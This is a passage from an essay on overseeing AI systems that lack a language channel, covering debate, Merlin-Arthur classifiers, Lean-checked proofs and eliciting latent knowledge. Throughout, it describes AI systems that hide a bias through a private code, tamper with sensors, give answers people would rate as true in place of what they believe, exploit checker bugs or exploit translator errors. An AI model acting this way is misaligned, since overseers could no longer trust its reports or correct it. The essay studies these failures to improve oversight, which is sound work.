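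The look-up matters because the program always answers it correctly instead of passing it to X. Each problem has a few basic questions like this, and they are the algorithm's only direct source of facts. In another problem, the algorithm has to find the shortest route from one point in a network to another. It asks X for the first stop, then uses a basic question to check whether a link to that stop exists. If there is no link, it returns a question mark instead of building on X's mistake.

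The experiments show that a model can learn through amplification without understanding language, as long as someone has already worked out how to split the problem and recombine the parts. The researchers had no such method for realistic tasks like comparing two transit systems, and they expect that imitating the human's part there might require a high-quality language model.

### When true evidence is a code

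Evidence can be real and still not support the conclusion. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which a network called Arthur classifies an image or a record after seeing only a small part of it. Merlin chooses parts that help Arthur get the right answer, and Morgana chooses parts that might lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the part, and may answer "Don't know".

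Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a private code. Suppose the images show boats and islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn the code and classify every image correctly, although the patches are worthless as evidence. But Morgana could send a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur would classify it as an island. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" when it sees only sea or sky, and Merlin has to send something that distinguishes boats from islands.

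This leads to a guarantee about precision, the probability that another example containing the same part belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right answer with Merlin's help, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong answer, each for whichever class is worse. If there are two equally common classes, Merlin's average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s)

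The factor k is larger if the data contain parts that are spread widely across one class but concentrated in a few examples of the other, and if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding persuasive parts. If both error rates are 5%, the precision is guaranteed to be at least 90% when k is 1, but only 71% when k is 6. The researchers cannot confirm that k is small for a real data set. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound they calculated by assuming a small k.

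They also tried to make Merlin conceal a bias. They trained the system on census records to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one item from each record and was penalized for showing the person's sex. When the training ignored Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer the person's sex from that choice. When the training took Morgana into account, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. Merlin stopped showing it when the penalty was much higher, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated either.

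An agent and a judge that learn together may develop a private code, whatever form their messages take. The MNIST judge couldn't develop one because it stopped learning before the games began. Arthur keeps learning, so it needs an adversary to guard against one.

### Evidence for a medical treatment

Medical decisions are closer to the work that people want to oversee. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) applies debate to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the records of 18,585 patients. At any time, 44 features describe a patient, and the system can choose among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two agents argue for different doses by revealing six of the patient's features to a judge that sees nothing else about the patient.

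The judge is a neural network trained on comparisons between a doctor's actual decision and a random alternative. Given six random features, it picked the doctor's decision 65% of the time. When an agent selected six features to support that decision, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. Features chosen by SHAP, a common method for finding which inputs most influenced a model, raised it to only about 70%.

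The researchers then trained new adversaries to confuse the judge and let them choose half the features. Accuracy fell to 38% when the agent defending the doctor's decision had learned to argue without an opponent, but stayed at about 85% when it had learned by debating. This is the paper's most useful result, because it distinguishes evidence that only seems convincing from evidence that still convinces after an opponent replies.

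Debate outcomes also served as a reward for a system that chooses treatments. This system favoured the doctor's decision about as often as one whose judge saw all 44 features. However, its performance, estimated from patients' survival, fell further behind as debate made up more of the reward.

This experiment counts whatever the doctor did as the right treatment, so the judge has no way to recognise a better one. Rejecting a random dose is also easier than choosing between two that a doctor might seriously consider, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the judge would do on difficult medical decisions.

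### Where the standard comes from

The games all have evidence that the agents can't fake, a small set of possible moves, and a standard for the right answer that people set beforehand.

| Game | Message | Why an agent can't fake it | Standard for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | A move | Both players and the scorer see the board | The rules |
| Handwritten digits | A pixel | The judge receives its real value | Labels on the images |
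| Amplification's toy problems | A sequence of symbols | The program answers the basic questions | A fixed recipe for combining subanswers |
| Merlin and Arthur | Part of an image or record | The part must come from the original | Class labels |
| Sepsis treatment | A patient feature | The value comes from the medical record | The doctor's decision |

These conditions don't guarantee that every protocol will work. In Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment with pairs of small networks, debate brought no improvement, but questioning a single prover worked well. The researchers think a good line of questioning was harder for the verifier to learn with two provers.

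When the question is whether a plan is safe, or whether people would want it, much of the evidence concerns events that haven't happened yet, so an agent can't reveal it the way it reveals a pixel. A simulation could sometimes replace that evidence, but an agent that controlled the simulation's random events could make an unlikely outcome look normal.

The list of moves is also a problem. If the agents in the holiday debate could have revealed only temperatures and prices, neither could have mentioned the late passport. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that it is difficult to define a clear and expressive set of arguments outside cases like theirs, where a patient's features are an obvious choice. When the evidence has to support a piece of text, they suggest using sentences, paragraphs or references as the arguments.

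Even a true and relevant fact may not settle whether people want something. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), two agents argue about an image classifier's decision by exchanging features that a neural network has learned, instead of sentences. An agent may treat a feature as support even if the other agent offered it as an objection. In the paper's example, about choosing a pizzeria, one agent objects that the pizza has pineapple on it, and the other likes pineapple and counts this in the restaurant's favour. The game works for explaining what the classifier did, but a judge choosing the restaurant would need to know what the diners like.

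Theories of debate leave value questions to a person. In their work on prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret the disputed computation as a plan or set of instructions in natural language that relies on human judgment at certain points. Their 2026 paper lists as an open problem how such value questions affect the amount a judge has to read.

Someone who can't describe a good backflip can still choose the better of two, and a judge model could learn from many such choices, as the sepsis judge learned from doctors' decisions. This is reasonable when the person can see everything important. It is much less reliable for safety, because a plan can be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to display and no earlier example contained. Someone first has to point out the danger, and the judge has to understand why it matters, and words are by far the most flexible way to do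 that.

A judge can also use words together with evidence that is not in words. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden image shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything to the judge, true or false, but each may also reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye, Bob might reply that it is a blade of grass. Alice then points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and revealing it settles the argument. Often neither player needs to reveal a pixel, because a player who doesn't dispute a claim about one has in effect conceded it.

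By contrast, the judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) sees only what the debaters write about an image, so it can't check a disputed description against a pixel. In informal games on Irving and colleagues' website, the honest player usually won. The researchers didn't try a version with AI players because they thought the images would probably require natural language or common sense. They also accept that someone could believe debate works for images of cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

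## Can machine-checked proofs replace readable arguments?

A formal proof is the clearest case of a message that no person needs to read, because a computer program can check it step by step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this checking as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such checking used to be practical only for a few famous theorems, because people had to translate each proof by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

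### How a checker accepts or rejects a proof

Mathematicians and AI systems now mostly use Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a label for a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Suppose p is a proof of "if A, then B" and q is a proof of A. Applying p to q gives a proof of B. Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept a proof, uses fixed rules to work out what p and q prove, and rejects the proof if q proves something even slightly different from A. It checks every step this way, back to the axioms or to theorems it has already checked.

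A proof checker gives the same result regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. The proof could come from a system that reasons in activations, or from one that knows Lean but no human language. A persuasive style doesn't help a proof pass either, though it could mislead the learned verifiers in prover–verifier training.

The kernel is still software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement,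 assuming ordinary set theory.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. It says that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

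A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with over 100,000 definitions. The certification answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
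2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Only the first question needed human judgment about mathematics, and nobody had to read the 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it used a construction that version did not support. Another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five files, then passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. These are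 good ways for a checker to fail, because neither checker approved anything it could not finish checking.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company that had announced the proof. This conflict of interest is a minor problem because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks, and many people did. It would be a serious problem if the proof were a written argument.

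On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a roughly 76,000-line proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 794 of its files and checked it with six kernels, all of which accepted it. The shorter proof adds very little for a judge who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but it is more useful to people who want to know why. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument with the help of AI models. On 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain the proof to one another.

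### What people still have to read

To trust the result, a person has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines for the statements and axioms, including those for a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. The main statement is that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

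Someone has to read the axioms because Lean lets an author assume things without proof, or leave a gap marked "sorry". Either would show up in the list of axioms a theorem depends on. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The condition that s is not 1 shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), who wrote the formal statement, recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their first version left this condition out. If the arbitrary value had been zero, their "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem by reading the statement. The value is about −0.977, so the mistake was harmless, but no proof checker would have reported it,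 because the statement was valid Lean and a checker only verifies that a proof fits its statement.

Buzzard gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because experts had already checked the definitions it needs. Other statements take much more reading. In October 2026, the AI company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups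 on the list. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state formally.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would think the check covered more than it did.

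### Compared with a debate about a long proof

In Irving and colleagues' debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the judge also doesn't have to read the proof, because Alice names the first mistake and the judge checks only a single inference.

Lean checks every inference, so it doesn't need an opponent to find flaws, which is a large advantage when a flaw is hard to find. In a debate, a false proof can go unrefuted because the opponent knows it is wrong but can't say where. Lean's kernel would reject the proof at the faulty step, however well the author had hidden the flaw.

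Debate, though, can start from an ordinary written proof, with no need to translate it first. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Pointing to particular passages in a long text is close to what Alice does.

Debate could also help people check whether the definitions describe the intended objects, which Lean does not verify. One debater might claim that a definition describes the wrong group, and a judge could compare that definition with a textbook instead of reading all 5,600 lines. The judge would need to understand the textbook, or at least the debaters' account of it, so this check would still depend on language.

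### Models that prove their own answers

Lean's kernel is an example of a fixed verifier, a checking procedure written by hand, not trained. In 2024 Amit and others proposed Self-Proving Models, which learn to prove each answer they give to such a verifier. Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60. To prove it, the model can supply 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. Because of that equation, any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so no common divisor can be larger. The proof contains no words, and the verifier doesn't need a method for finding greatest common divisors.

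*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that different standards apply to the verifier and the model. The verifier must resist every possible prover, including one built to deceive it, while the model's success at proving true answers is only an average over the questions it is likely to receive. A user can therefore trust an answer that passes, but the model may sometimes be right and fail to prove it. For oversight, failing to prove a right answer is better than accepting a wrong one, provided it doesn't happen so often that people stop using the verifier.

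*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends this approach to human verifiers, who get tired and make mistakes. A person questions a language model about one claim, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. The paper calls this verifiability without transparency, because the person never sees the model's internal state or learns how it reached the answer. It needs several conditions:

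- The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay the same throughout.
- There must be a known limit on how often a check would pass if the claim were false, whatever the model replied.
- There must also be a known limit on how often the person carries out a check wrongly.
- The person must fix the amount of evidence required in advance, and reject the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

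The second condition is hard to meet. In the paper's main example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking requirements at random. If one of 20 requirements is violated, a random check misses it 95% of the time. The organiser would need 59 such checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%, and checking all 20 requirements would be quicker.

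Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to reveal any error. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both the tables and the claimed result by the same random list of zeros and ones, then see whether the answers agree. This takes far less arithmetic than the full multiplication, and a wrong result passes at most half the time. The chance that a wrong result passes five checks, each with a new random list, is at most 1 in 32.

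More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a person and model together get each check right 98% of the time, they will get all five checks of a true claim right about 90% of the time, but all 59 only about 30% of the time. The paper shows that five easy checks on a table product can meet its targets for both kinds of error when one long calculation requiring the same effort can't. However, this result depends on assumptions about how demanding each calculation would be, and the experiments didn't involve people.

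### Questions without a formal statement

These methods all start from an exact claim. Claims like "this advice is honest" and "this plan is harmless" are not exact, and there is no agreed formal definition of either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes claims without a definite truth value from its model.

There is a reasonable case for formalising more safety questions anyway. Parts of many of them are easy to state exactly, such as whether a program can write to files outside its own folder. If a machine can settle those parts, people have more time for the rest. A specification is also usually far shorter than the argument that something meets it, and people can reuse it many times, so it is worth reading carefully. People can also test a specification. Artificial Wasteland removed the conditions in the Riemann statements one at a time and used Lean to prove what changed.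 For example, the statement is false without the exception for −2, −4 and so on. Formal work also takes much less effort with AI. Hales mentions a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and similar efforts could produce libraries of definitions for software or engineering.

Honesty is hard to define formally. Suppose an adviser recommends an investment fund and says, truthfully, that it has beaten the market for five years, but leaves out its high fees. A definition that only requires every sentence to be true would count this as honest. One that requires the adviser to mention everything relevant needs a definition of relevance, and one that forbids leaving the client with a false belief needs a formal model of the client. People choose between such definitions by talking through examples like this one. If an AI system writes the definition, the judge still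 has to assess it, and a specification of 10,000 lines may be no easier to judge than a long argument.

Mathematics also has a safeguard that may not carry over. Buzzard says the strongest evidence that Axiom Math stated its classification theorem correctly is that its system proved it. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false, and so unprovable. Leaving something out of a definition of harmlessness, however, makes a proof easier to find. If the definition doesn't mention damage to water supplies, more plans satisfy it, and a capable system searching for a plan it can prove harmless may well find one that poisons a river. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't be evidence that the definition was right.

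Formal proof is a poor substitute for readable arguments about honesty or harm, but it can greatly reduce how much of an argument people have to read. In some theories of debate, an algorithm checks everything except a few questions left to human judgment, and the person answering those questions still has to understand each one.

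## Can a system without language be trained to answer questions about what it knows?

AlphaStar learned to play the video game StarCraft without having to explain its moves. In the comments under his post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. A commenter replied that it probably would have been, if its developers had done this carefully.

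The commenter was apparently Paul Christiano, who helped devise both debate and amplification. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* quotes the proposal that prompted Kokotajlo's question and credits it to "Paul". The proposal is that if a system can't explain itself to a judge, developers can train it to. This is the main constructive reply to the lack of a language channel.

### Joint training

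Kokotajlo argued that a system trained only to debate would probably be weak, while a strong system retrained to debate might already have its own objectives and hide them. He concluded that developers who wanted to keep up with their rivals would have to deliberately create a misaligned system and then find a way to align it.

Christiano proposed training an agent and a question-answerer together from the start, with every update to the network affecting both. The aim is that at each point in training the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". Developers would then never have a powerful agent that they couldn't question.

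Christiano also had a reason that doesn't depend on hidden objectives. An agent that plays millions of games picks up patterns that a few thousand questions and answers would never reveal. He thought a question-answerer added afterwards couldn't use those patterns, so it would be less capable than the agent. If developers use the answers to decide what to reward, and the agent can foresee that a plan will cause a disaster but the question-answerer can't, the question-answerer will call the plan harmless and the agent will be rewarded for it.

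Christiano's wider approach relies heavily on such answers. One objection is that an agent might learn only to appear to do what its operator wants. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* responds that developers would also train the agent to answer questions about its actions in a way people can understand.

### What answering questions would cost

Christiano split the AlphaStar question in two. The first question is whether a network could both play StarCraft and answer questions while being only slightly larger than one that just plays. He called this "a key premise for the whole project" and thought it reasonably likely, because the network only has to answer questions whose answers it already knows. The second is whether joint training could find that network in only slightly more time, and he thought it probably could. Most of his uncertainty was about details, such as what it means for a network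 to know something.

The premise is more plausible for some questions than for others. AlphaStar has to notice an approaching attack to play well, so reporting the attack should take little extra work. Explaining why it built a certain unit could be harder if it was following a learned pattern and never represented a reason. A question about economic policy would require knowledge that StarCraft doesn't teach. Joint training might therefore produce a system that can answer questions about StarCraft but can't usefully debate anything else. That would still be enough for a judge who only needs to oversee its play.

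Human answers are also slow to collect. Irving and colleagues point out that a simulated environment may generate training examples much faster than people can answer questions, which would put any method that needs human input at a disadvantage. They suggest training models to predict people's judgments, so that people judge only some of the examples.

Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways a safe system can be competitive. It is resource-competitive if it costs about the same as an equally powerful unsafe system, and date-competitive if developers can build it equally early. A talking AlphaStar that cost three times as much but was ready on the same day would be only date-competitive. Kokotajlo was more concerned about dates, since a delay leaves a period in which people can build powerful unsafe systems but not equally powerful safe ones.

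### Adding a question-answerer to a finished agent

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) tests the arrangement that Christiano wanted to avoid. An agent explores a simulated environment, and a separate network, the decoder, learns to answer questions in English about the colours, shapes, numbers and positions of the objects the agent has seen. The decoder starts from the agent's internal state and then reads the question. The researchers prevent the decoder's training from changing the agent.

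The agent doesn't change under this arrangement, so it can't become worse at its task. The decoder can use patterns that the agent has learned, which partly answers Christiano's objection to adding language later. But the decoder can't recover anything that the agent didn't retain. If the agent passes a red ball and has no use for the colour, it may not store the colour. Joint training could push the agent to remember it, but would leave the agent with less capacity for other things.

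A tool for reading activations can be much simpler than this decoder. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes, which predict a chosen fact from a weighted sum of activations. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and trained the probes to predict facts about individual squares that depend on the agent's later actions. The agent has no words for these facts. The researchers chose and named the concepts, so they can use a probe to answer only a question they had already thought of.

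In both experiments, the researchers can find out the right answers, because the simulation contains the colour of every object and anyone can watch where the Sokoban agent goes next. Training a question-answerer is much harder when the system has information that nobody can check.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines that case. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's main part is a predictor, which takes in a camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera would then show. People rate some of these videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

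Some of those actions are too complicated for a person to follow. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. But it outputs only video, so it has no way to report the tampering.

The proposed solution is a reporter, a component trained to answer questions about what another system knows, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It shares the part of the network in which the predictor infers what is happening. The whole system should do its original job about as well as before, with similar running time and training computation. These limits on time and computation are close to the premise of the AlphaStar exchange. The system should also answer in natural language. The difficult requirement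 is honesty, which means never giving an answer that it clearly knows to be worse than another.

### Two reporters with the same reward

Developers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand. They might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training.

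The direct translator reads the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what is at every position (x, y, z), while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which of the three descriptions fits it.

The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the proposed actions and the predicted video. It uses none of the predictor's other information.

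| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label available in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and perfectly fakes the picture | No | Yes | None that people can supply reliably |

If the two reporters give the same answer to every training question, any reward calculated from their answers will be the same for both, so it can't favor the direct translator. Which reporter training produces then depends on other features of the training algorithm, such as a bias toward simpler solutions.

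Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training scenes contain a trick that fools the people labelling them. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator gives the true answer each time and matches only 990. Training would therefore favour the human simulator.

None of this requires the predictor to have goals. Kokotajlo later accepted that his dilemma might not arise if the strongest systems turned out not to be agents, but the problem with the reporter would remain. That problem also applies to systems that already use language. Christiano and colleagues think language models may become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. If so, it would become less clear whether the models were explaining what they believe or predicting what a person would say. A system that can communicate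 in language therefore isn't guaranteed to draw on what it knows when it does.

The report looks for methods that work however the predictor reasons. One researcher proposes a training method, another looks for any coherent case in which it would fail, and a single such case is enough to reject it. The counterexamples are therefore good evidence that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but weak evidence that it would fail in practice. Optimists about the problem often expect ordinary training on easy questions to produce honest answers to hard ones, and the report doesn't rule this out.

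### Better labels

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool another person who is watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9. The observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator labels the scene as tampering. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the wrong answer, while the direct translator gets the right one.

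But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more careful person, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would answer as well as the direct translator throughout training and would fail only when the AI used a trick no person could have thought of, such as corrupting the computer's memory through a physical effect unknown to people.

Developers could respond by helping people learn more. Christiano and colleagues consider using debate or amplification to help the operator learn new science, and assume that these methods work as intended. They still find a counterexample, because acquiring some kinds of knowledge may take far fewer resources by training a network than by doing science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second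 model might take far more resources to train.

With a similar amount of computation, people might therefore never learn everything the predictor knows, even with help from honest debaters. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed person this effort could produce and still miss a theft that the predictor understands. This seriously limits debate as well as reporters, because a debater can teach the judge only what it can explain, and explaining something may take more computation than knowing it.

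### Penalties and rewards for the reporter

Christiano and colleagues also try to favour the direct translator by penalising computation time. The human simulator has to infer from the video what a person would conclude, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Honest answers might therefore take less time and incur a smaller penalty.

The direct translator's advantage could disappear if the predictor's model of the world is very large. With 10¹³ variables, checking whether the diamond is in the room may require looking at a great many of them. The human model stays the same size, so imitating a person could eventually take less computation than translating. The researchers regard this counterexample as more hopeful than the earlier ones, because the direct translator might keep its advantage by reusing the predictor's computation if the training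 questions required hard enough reasoning.

ARC later held a contest for new ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose the predicted video is identical in two scenes, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to answer "Yes" both times. The direct translator can tell the scenes apart, so its answers are harder to predict from the video. However, a dishonest reporter can earn the same reward by varying its answers at random.

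In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a method could work in every case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Work since 2021

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a more limited aim. When the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond, it is usually because the diamond will still be there. The aim is to detect when the predictor makes the same prediction for an unusual reason, such as tampering. A detector like this wouldn't have to answer questions, so it would be useful even if the predictor had no language. But it wouldn't explain what the unusual reason was. The reason may be harmless, and a person deciding whether to stop the plan would need some other way to find out.

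A more recent result explains why better labels kept failing. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define honesty and the variables that a person can't observe. They prove that no training method is certain to produce an honest agent if it uses only feedback on the agent's behaviour, even if that feedback is perfect. An agent can learn to give answers that people would rate as true, instead of the answers it believes.

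The theorem rules out only certainty, so behavioural training may still produce honest agents most of the time. Nor does it rule out methods that examine how an agent computes its answers, which Christiano and colleagues had already thought necessary. Sharing a network gives joint training no special protection. If developers reward the question-answerer only for its answers, it too could learn to say what people would believe.

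*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use what language models already know about evaluators. During training, the model learns to respond to many levels of oversight, from poor to good. After training, developers ask it to respond as though an ideal evaluator were checking its work. The paper cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their activations contain information related to truth. This makes the idea reasonable for language models. But no training example can come from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from imperfect ones, and it might imagine an unusually careful person instead of reporting what it knows. A system like AlphaStar would probably not have a concept of an evaluator to extrapolate from.

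### Debaters that read each other's activations

An opponent in a debate could examine what a system knows without waiting for a reporter. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each of two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the other's activations from earlier turns. Both can be copies of one network, so Bob reads Alice's activations in a form close to his own, and the game becomes more like a single agent arguing with itself. During training, Bob must treat Alice's activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise Alice could learn to adjust them to influence what he does.

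In the vault, Alice might say that the diamond is safe while her activations represent a tampered camera. Bob could notice this, and telling the judge would help him win. A reporter trained only on people's labels isn't rewarded for revealing what people missed.

The judge then hears Alice say that the camera is working and Bob say that it isn't. Bob needs evidence that the judge can follow, such as a change in the camera's software or a missing reflection that should be visible. If the trick depends on physics that the judge has never heard of, Bob may lose even if he knows exactly how Alice is lying.

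Quoting the activations wouldn't settle the argument either. A human judge can easily understand a pixel that a debater reveals, but not ten thousand activations, even if nobody has altered them. Bob could also claim to see a lie in the activations of an honest Alice, and the judge couldn't tell this accusation from a true one.

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes attaching a record of each debater's computation to its argument, detailed enough for transparency tools to analyse. If those tools could show a human judge where a network represents a tampered camera, the judge could check Bob's accusation. The judge would then rely on the tools to translate, so the verdict would be only as reliable as the tools.

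Letting debaters read each other's activations helps most when they can already use language and the difficulty is finding lies. Two copies of AlphaStar could read each other's activations and predict each other's moves, but neither could report what it found to a person.

### Judges that read activations

A judge model could read the activations directly, without a debater describing them. Irving and colleagues already expected models to judge most debates, because human time is expensive. They thought a judge model could be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could test the judge by showing the same debate to a person and comparing the verdicts.

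Neither reason for trusting the judge applies easily to a judge that reads activations. Interpreting a stronger system's internal state may be harder than following its arguments, so a weaker model might not manage it. A person also can't give a verdict on a list of activations, so there is no human verdict to compare with the judge's. Developers could check the judge only on scenes where they know the truth from another source.

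Also training the judge on such scenes leaves the same ambiguity as training the reporter in the vault. The judge could learn to recognise activations that represent a missing diamond, or activations that represent a person noticing that the diamond is missing. Both rules give the right verdict whenever people can see what happened. Replacing a written answer with a score doesn't help to distinguish the two rules.

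If a system is rewarded for satisfying a judge that reads its activations, training may also change the activations to satisfy the judge without changing the plan. If the judge kept learning too, the two could end up sharing a private code, as Merlin and Arthur did with their patches of sea and sky. Keeping the judge fixed would prevent this, but the system could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

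Staged thefts offer a better test. Developers could have someone steal the diamond in ways that fool the camera, keep the true outcome from the judge, and count how many thefts it detects. Catching nearly all of them, including kinds absent from the judge's training, would justify some trust in it. But people can stage only tricks they know, so a good score would be much weaker evidence that the judge could detect a theft that relied on physics nobody understands.

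## What does an imperfect translation do to each protocol?

A system that can't write for a judge might still take part in an oversight protocol through a translator, a model that turns its output or activations into a form the judge can read. The translation will probably be lossy, meaning that it drops, blurs or distorts some of what the original contained. Suppose a system's message amounts to "the pump will probably fail above 80 degrees". A translator could damage it in four ways:

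| Loss | What the translator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | "The pump will probably fail" |
| Blurring | Gives different messages the same translation | "The pump may fail if it gets hot", whether the limit is 60 degrees or 80 |
| Consistent bias | Makes the same mistake every time | "Probably" always becomes "possibly" |
| Exploitable error | Makes a rare mistake that a system can find and use | An unusual phrasing turns 80 into 800, and a debater learns to use it |

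These can overlap. Rounding a number is a form of blurring, for example, and a debater can exploit it.

### Debate with rounded numbers

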